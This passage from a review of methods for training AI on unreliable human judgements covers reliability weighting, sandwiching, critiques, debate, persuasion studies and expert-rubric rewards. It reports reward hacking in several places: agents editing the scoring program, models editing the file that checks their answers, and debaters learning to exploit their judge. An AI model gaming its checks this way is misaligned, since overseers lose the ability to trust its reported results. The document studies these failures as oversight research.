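| All labels, ordinary training | 84.6% | 70.8% | 88.2% | 61.3% |
| All labels, majority vote | 84.9% | 66.6% | 86.7% | 61.6% |
| All labels, Dawid and Skene's method | 91.6% | 69.9% | 88.6% | 60.6% |
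| All labels, REALM | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.3% | 61.5% |
| Correct labels | 96.3% | 74.4% | 90.8% | 70.2% |

REALM helped most when each item had only one label. It made no real difference on the emotion labels, where the raters were about equally reliable. On toxicity, training on the majority vote was worse than training on every label separately.

The errors came from real people, which makes the results more convincing than most in this area. But the researchers built each group from the workers who agreed most and least often with the correct labels, so the workers differed more than they would in an ordinary workforce. The workers could also read everything they were judging, unlike the English-only rater.

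### Giving doubtful feedback less weight

Another approach leaves the judges' error rates alone and makes the learner cautious about rewards on which judges disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

μ / (1 + λ(α σₘ + β σₕ))

The numerator μ is the average value that several networks predict for the action, σₘ is how much the networks disagree, and σₕ is how much the human judges disagree. The other letters are weights. If all the weights are 1, an action with a predicted value of 10 and a total disagreement of 4 scores 2. An action with a predicted value of 4 and a total disagreement of 0.5 scores 2.7, so the learner prefers it.

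The formula works only for positive values. With a disagreement of 4, an action worth −10 would score −2 and rank above an action that is certainly worth −3.

Singha tested the method on small grids containing traps that gave a tempting reward. On the largest grid, an ordinary deep Q-network visited the traps about 43 times per episode and the cautious learner fewer than 3 times, a claimed reduction of 93.6%. But the cautious learner averaged a reward of only 1.2 per episode, although the goal was worth 10, so it may have avoided the goal too. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the cautious learner made 10 trap visits in 100 episodes on a grid of the same size, whereas the earlier rate implies 274. The size of the effect is therefore unclear, and the judges were simulated.

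The method assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where there is more disagreement, so it is sensitive to a lone dissenter. If two English-only raters approve translation B and a bilingual rater rejects it, the disagreement lowers B's score from 0.67 to 0.42 (with the weights at 1 and no disagreement between networks). But if one of three raters rejects the faithful translation A for its stiff wording, A gets the same penalty. If all three raters miss the error in B, B gets no penalty because they don't disagree.

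### Using people only to guide the search

An engineer can also stop using human judgements as rewards. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) use them only to decide where a robot should explore. Their method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), works as follows:

1. A person sees two situations that the robot has reached and says which is closer to the goal.
2. A network fitted to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model estimates the distance from each situation to the goal.
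3. The robot returns to an earlier situation, usually one that seems close to the goal, and tries random actions from there.
4. The policy learns from every attempt by treating the place the robot actually reached as the place it was meant to reach.

The last step keeps human errors out of the policy's training. If people send the robot to the wrong room, the recorded actions still correctly show how to get there. Bad advice wastes time, but the robot picks where to return partly at random, so it sometimes goes to places that people ranked low. A setting controls how closely this choice follows the human comparisons.

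Torne and colleagues tested HuGE with 109 people in 13 countries. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, and most spent about two minutes on the task. They watched a video of a simulated robot arm opening a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, then judged which of two pictures was closer to that result. The robot learned the task from their 2,678 answers, and did better than with answers from a program that used a simple distance formula. It also did better than with 1,670 answers from four people, but the larger group gave more answers, so this is a poor test of whether a larger crowd helps.

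The researchers studied errors separately, using a program as the judge. In a simulated four-room building, where the starting point was about 1.6 units from the goal, they added random errors of about 1 unit to the program's distances. The network's scores then marked three places as likely goals, only one of which was right. The robot took longer but still learned to reach the goal. A policy trained to maximise this network's score could have settled at one of the wrong places. Across six simulated tasks, HuGE also ended closer to the goal than a policy trained on a reward network fitted to comparisons.

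HuGE depends on a program being able to recognise which situation the robot has reached, so it is most useful for tasks where success is hard to find but can be easily verified. A program can easily check a simulated cabinet door, because the simulator records the door's position. A translation system has no equivalent record of whether its output kept the meaning of the German.

### When most of the judges are wrong

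Labels on yes-or-no questions are not enough alone to determine whether the majority is right. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 10% of the time. If all the correct answers were reversed, the first judge would be right 10% of the time and the other two 90%, but the three would still give the same labels with the same probabilities. Starting a program from the majority vote assumes the second case, in which most of the judges are usually right.

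This assumption can lead the method to ignore the only judge who notices an error. On the earlier panel of three English-only judges and one who reads German, Dawid and Skene's method would start with the majority vote, which always matches the first three judges. It would therefore estimate their accuracy at 100% and the fourth judge's at 50%, since the fourth agrees with them only half the time. It would then give the fourth judge's votes no weight, and further rounds would not change these estimates.

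Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated a wrong majority on two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. One judge was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. With only two options, the weaker judges usually chose the same wrong answer, so they were not "near-random", as the paper calls them. When all three judged every question, the 250-million-parameter model reached 39% accuracy with a majority vote and 35% with Dawid and Skene's method. With REALM it reached 65%, close to the 68% it reached with correct labels.

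REALM followed the dissenter's labels even though its formula would have fitted the full set of labels better if the model had learned the majority's wrong answers. The most likely explanation is that some of the model's first predictions were already right, so they matched the good judge's labels. Two other results support this, both with one label per question. When the researchers made the reliability estimates adjust more slowly, accuracy fell to about 40%, presumably because the model learned the majority's answers first. As they increased the number of poor judges from two to four to nine, accuracy fell from 65% to 54% to 44%, which is below chance.

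A translation model that knows German well might similarly learn to trust the bilingual judge. But if the model tends to drop the "not", the judges who approve its mistakes will look reliable. Lay judges are most likely to need the model's help on subjects they know least about, and the method works there only if the model's errors differ from theirs.

The same paper tests what it calls systematic errors, where each judge always makes the same kind of mistake. On questions with four or five options, each judge makes a different mistake, so no two judges agree on a wrong answer. On questions with two or three options, the formula for these errors makes one judge's "mistakes" correct. This probably explains why ordinary training beat REALM in seven of nine such tests on three-option medical questions. The experiment therefore does not show how REALM would handle judges who all prefer fluent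 but wrong translations.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that any learning algorithm can be misled without some assumption about how rewards are corrupted. Wang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that errors follow fixed rates. Instead of assuming that the majority is right, a learner could use a few answers known to be right. On 20 expert-checked translations, half of them faithful, the three English-only judges in the example would each get about 10 right, and the judge who reads German would get all 20.

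## Can lay judges be helped, or replaced, where they cannot check?

Weighting judges by their reliability works only if at least one of them can see the mistake. When none of them can, as with the English-only rater, an engineer must either give them something that makes the mistake visible or base the reward on something other than their approval. Researchers have tried both, usually with a language model's help.

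### Sandwiching

When lay judges cannot tell whether an answer is right, researchers need another way to find out whether a method of helping them works. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Lay participants use the method under test to try to get reliable answers from the model, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts score the results only at the end. If the results are poor, the researchers change the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because on some future tasks there may be no expert to correct it.

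Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first human study of this kind. They used the simplest method available, letting people chat with an assistant model with 52 billion parameters. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. The other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. The researchers used an answer key in place of the experts.

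| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, so they were not just copying its answers. But on the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy justified. When the group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to question it. These answers would make better training labels than unaided people's answers, but about a fifth of the labels with the highest confidence would be wrong.

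Bowman and colleagues based the results for each task on only four people, after excluding one who had scored too well alone (84% and 89%) to resemble a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn which tactics worked. Nobody could show them the correct answer to a question that was truly beyond checking, although they seem to have learned little from the answers here, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

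*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in other studies of people working with AI, the benefits depended heavily on the task. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwiching design to software. A user who lacks the skills to verify a program steers a strong model, and an expert scores how closely the result matches what the user wanted.

### Critiques, smaller parts and quotations

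The most direct help is a critique. A second model points out possible faults in the output, and the judge checks whether they are real. For the warranty translation, a critique might point out that the German contains "nicht" but the English contains no negation. The English-only rater could not have found this fault but can confirm it with a dictionary. People can also rate the critiques to train the second model.

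*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a critique that a lay person could check. A model reviewing a set of test problems found that a file listed as a textbook chapter on causal inference was a copy of a public health school's home page. Someone who knows nothing about causal inference can confirm this by opening the file.

Critics miss things, however, and raise false alarms. Li and colleagues tested eight models on 169 records of AI agents doing machine-learning research, all of which contained cheating, such as editing the program that scored the work. The agent itself had cheated in 41 records, and a language model had inserted the cheating into the other 128, which were originally honest. A typical record contained 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. The best model found 73% of the cheating commands on average, and 30% of the commands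 it flagged were not cheats. Because every record contained cheating, the test doesn't show how often the model would raise a false alarm on a record with none. The researchers compared the flags with audited labels and did not measure how much the flags would help a person.

Unrequested explanations can do harm. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which simple explanations made people trust an AI system too much and lowered the human-AI team's performance. Teams also did worse when people saw the system's answer before trying the problem themselves.

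Another way to help lay judges is to split a task into parts they can check. Some participants in the 2022 study did this unprompted. They asked the model whether each of the four options was true, restarting the conversation each time, and looked for signs of uncertainty or contradiction. One of them found that this made the model less likely to invent context to support an answer. People with only five minutes per question rarely used the tactic. Bowman and colleagues did not measure its effect separately from the effects of other tactics.

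Splitting a task gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a verdict depends on ten parts and the judge has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right is about 60%. Some errors also don't belong to any single part, as when two clauses of a contract are each sound but contradict each other.

In the reading task, participants asked the model to quote the passage that contained the answer, so that they could find it in the story and read the text around it. Even a paraphrase often contained a distinctive phrase, such as "radium gun", that they could search for. This worked well for facts, but on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, the model more often invented details or relied on weak hints. Access to the source is not enough by itself, since the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment could also consult the passage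 and still accepted 65% of the trained model's wrong answers. One likely reason is that Bowman and colleagues' participants chose what to ask, while Wen and colleagues' judges read a finished argument from a model whose training had rewarded approval.

Training can also make solutions easier to check. *Confirmation bias* lists prover-verifier games, proposed in 2021, among the methods for this kind of supervision. In a typical version, one model writes solutions to problems with known answers, and a weaker model learns to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. The writer is rewarded for correct solutions that the weaker model accepts. Without the known answers, it would be rewarded for anything that convinced the checker, which is much the same incentive that led to tangled programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The method therefore has to train on problems with known answers,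 in the hope that the clearer style carries over to other problems. Even if the solutions become easier for a weaker model to check, that would not show that they become easier for people, since people and small models may have difficulty with different things.

### Debate

When a judge has only one helper, nobody challenges what the helper says. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a wrong argument, because the opponent has an incentive to point it out. The proposal depends on true answers being easier than false ones to defend against a capable opponent.

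*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. The five experiments involved a total of 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of opposing statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose the statement they believed, read one debate and chose again.

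Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Guessing between two statements gives 50%, so the improvement after debate is more impressive than the final score. The debate percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. If that was the size of the group, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the 9-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. Some of the gain might have come from people changing answers they were unsure of, because a group that starts below 50% will tend to improve that way.

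In another experiment, the final question was about a related claim that the debate had not covered, and accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as the benefit carrying over to the related claim, but the increase is not statistically significant. The best result came from weighted voting among several people, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Weaker models are a poor substitute for people in such tests. When Carro and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge, debate raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. Discussion among judges could also make their answers worse. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when those who were right had been more confident. In diverse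 panels, the pattern reversed.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) supports the case against a single adviser. Human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, and were significantly more accurate after debate. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and 9.9% with a debate. An engineer who gives more weight to confident judgements would give more weight to some of the mistakes judges made with a consultant.

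Debate seems to depend on the debaters knowing something the judge does not. In the earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate would work well for the warranty translation, because both models could read the German and one word would settle the dispute. It would work less well for a tax question that depends on a dozen interacting rules, since the honest side may have no short proof to show the judge.

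The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments followed instructions but were not trained to win, and such training changes the incentives. In a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues that the paper cites, reinforcement learning with a weaker model as the judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another cited study, by Kenton and colleagues, found that debate training reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards compared with standard training on AI feedback. These results are promising but experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

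### A helper that persuades too well

Critiques and debates work through argument, so a helper that is good at persuading people may persuade them of something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how persuasive current systems are in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policy issues themselves and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further. In a separate test, an AI system increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

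Much of the advantage seems to come from the amount of text. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the system did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

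The study did not test whether people judged correctly, because policy questions have no answer key and changing one's mind about them is not necessarily a mistake. No opponent challenged the AI system's claims, as one would in a debate. In a secondary result, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People evidently could not screen out false claims by impression, so a judge who relies on a helper needs a way to check its claims.

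A limit on length, like the 100 words per turn in Carro and colleagues' debates, should reduce the helper's advantage, but it doesn't make the remaining claims true. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. This fading helps little in training, because a judge gives a verdict straight after reading the argument, when the effect is strongest.

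### Rewards learned from expert writing

The other option is to stop using lay approval as the reward. Li and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on non-experts' rankings is limited by what those people can recognise, but that published work already shows what experts consider good. They call their method reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR).

The researchers first removed one section from a good research paper and had a language model write a replacement. Other language models preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 64% to 85% of cases. When they scored both versions with a rubric written by a language model, they scored the replacement higher every time. Using either the preferences or the scores as a reward would have trained a model to write less like the experts.

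RL-XAR changes the rubric until the expert's version wins:

1. A language model reads the rest of the paper and, following a standing instruction, writes a rubric for the missing section.
2. A judge model uses the rubric to score both the expert's section and a model's.
3. Another model sees where the model's section won and revises the standing instruction to widen the expert's lead. The revision is supposed to rest on real quality and not on superficial signs of who wrote the text.
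4. Policy-gradient training improves the writer on the rubric's scores, and the procedure starts again with the improved writer.

The revisions in step 3 needed only 52 examples from 13 papers. On held-out papers, the expert's average lead went from −4.2 to +2.8. The first rubrics were long checklists that rewarded fitting the whole paper into every section, while the later ones rewarded careful selection and economy. In the table, a score of 10 equals the human original. The last column shows how often the researchers preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's in a blind comparison.

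| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model | Blind comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 16 to 2 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 19 to 1 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 | – |

The scores come from rubrics that the method produced, and Li and colleagues accept that these rubrics may favour their model. The blind comparisons are more convincing, but they are small, and the judges had developed the method. The judges compared the trained model with the untrained one, so their judgments don't show that the trained model writes as well as an expert.

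The method is also open to overoptimisation. The first round of training on research papers raised the score on the first rubric from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human level, but lowered the score on the next rubric from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round fixed this. On stories, the average sentence grew to 27 words, compared with 17 in the human originals, and the judge model did not penalise this enough to prevent it. An extra reward calculated directly from sentence length and similar features reduced the average to about 20.

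RL-XAR requires no new annotation, but it needs plenty of published expert work and a strong judge model. The judge used in training had 2.4 trillion parameters. A judge with 27 billion ranked a model's stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones. Li and colleagues partly blame a weak judge for the poor Wikipedia result. The task may also have contributed, since the writer got only a title and a heading and had to supply the facts. A writer cannot learn whether a date is right from a rubric that rewards economy. RL-XAR is also hard to apply to private advice, because the best examples are seldom published with the client's circumstances.

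### Human examples combined with automatic checks

Where a program can check the result, human examples can supply the rest. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) present a method called VARL that trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell human work from the model's. The reward for output y is

r(y) = c(y) × D(y)

Here c(y) is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 otherwise, and D(y) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced it. An output that fails the check gets a reward of 0, regardless of D(y).

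The discriminator penalises features that the model overuses. Ordinary training on story quality led a model to give more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. If the discriminator saw equal numbers of human and model stories and used only the tone to classify them, it would give an ominous story a probability of about 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, of being human-written. The model would then get a higher reward by varying the tone.

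In a test on 500 faulty Python programs, VARL raised the share of successful repairs from 50% to 65%. Training on the automatic tests alone did about as well but taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch, even though it was told not to. VARL's repairs were about as small as people's, which should make them easier to review, but Damani and colleagues did not measure how well anyone could check them.

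Another test used arithmetic problems where the model could edit the file that checked its answers. A standard penalty for moving away from the starting model left the cheating rate above 96% at every strength tried. VARL reduced it to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the examples it learned from contained cheating. Those examples came from another language model, not from people. The result also depends on most of the examples being honest, because otherwise the discriminator would treat cheating as normal.

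VARL used 15,000 to 25,000 examples per task. Damani and colleagues say they reduced its instability in training but did not eliminate it. VARL also needs an automatic check, which rules out most advice and translation. For stories, a language model's preference replaced the check. VARL raised the win rate against human-written stories from 2% to 22%, but that preference may have its own blind spots.

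### A small number of expert labels

Experts can still judge some outputs directly, but rarely the thousands needed to train a reward network from scratch. A smaller set of expert labels can help researchers choose between judges, revise a rubric, or measure how often lay approval is wrong.

Suppose an expert checks 100 randomly chosen answers that lay judges approved and finds 20 wrong. The true error rate is then probably between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to show that approval is an unsafe reward. Rare errors are harder to catch. If one approved answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a sample of 100 will include no such answer about 90% of the time. The measurement also goes out of date as training changes the outputs, so the expert has to keep checking new samples. On questions where experts disagree, as they did on about half the items in MultiPref, one expert's label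 is only weak evidence.
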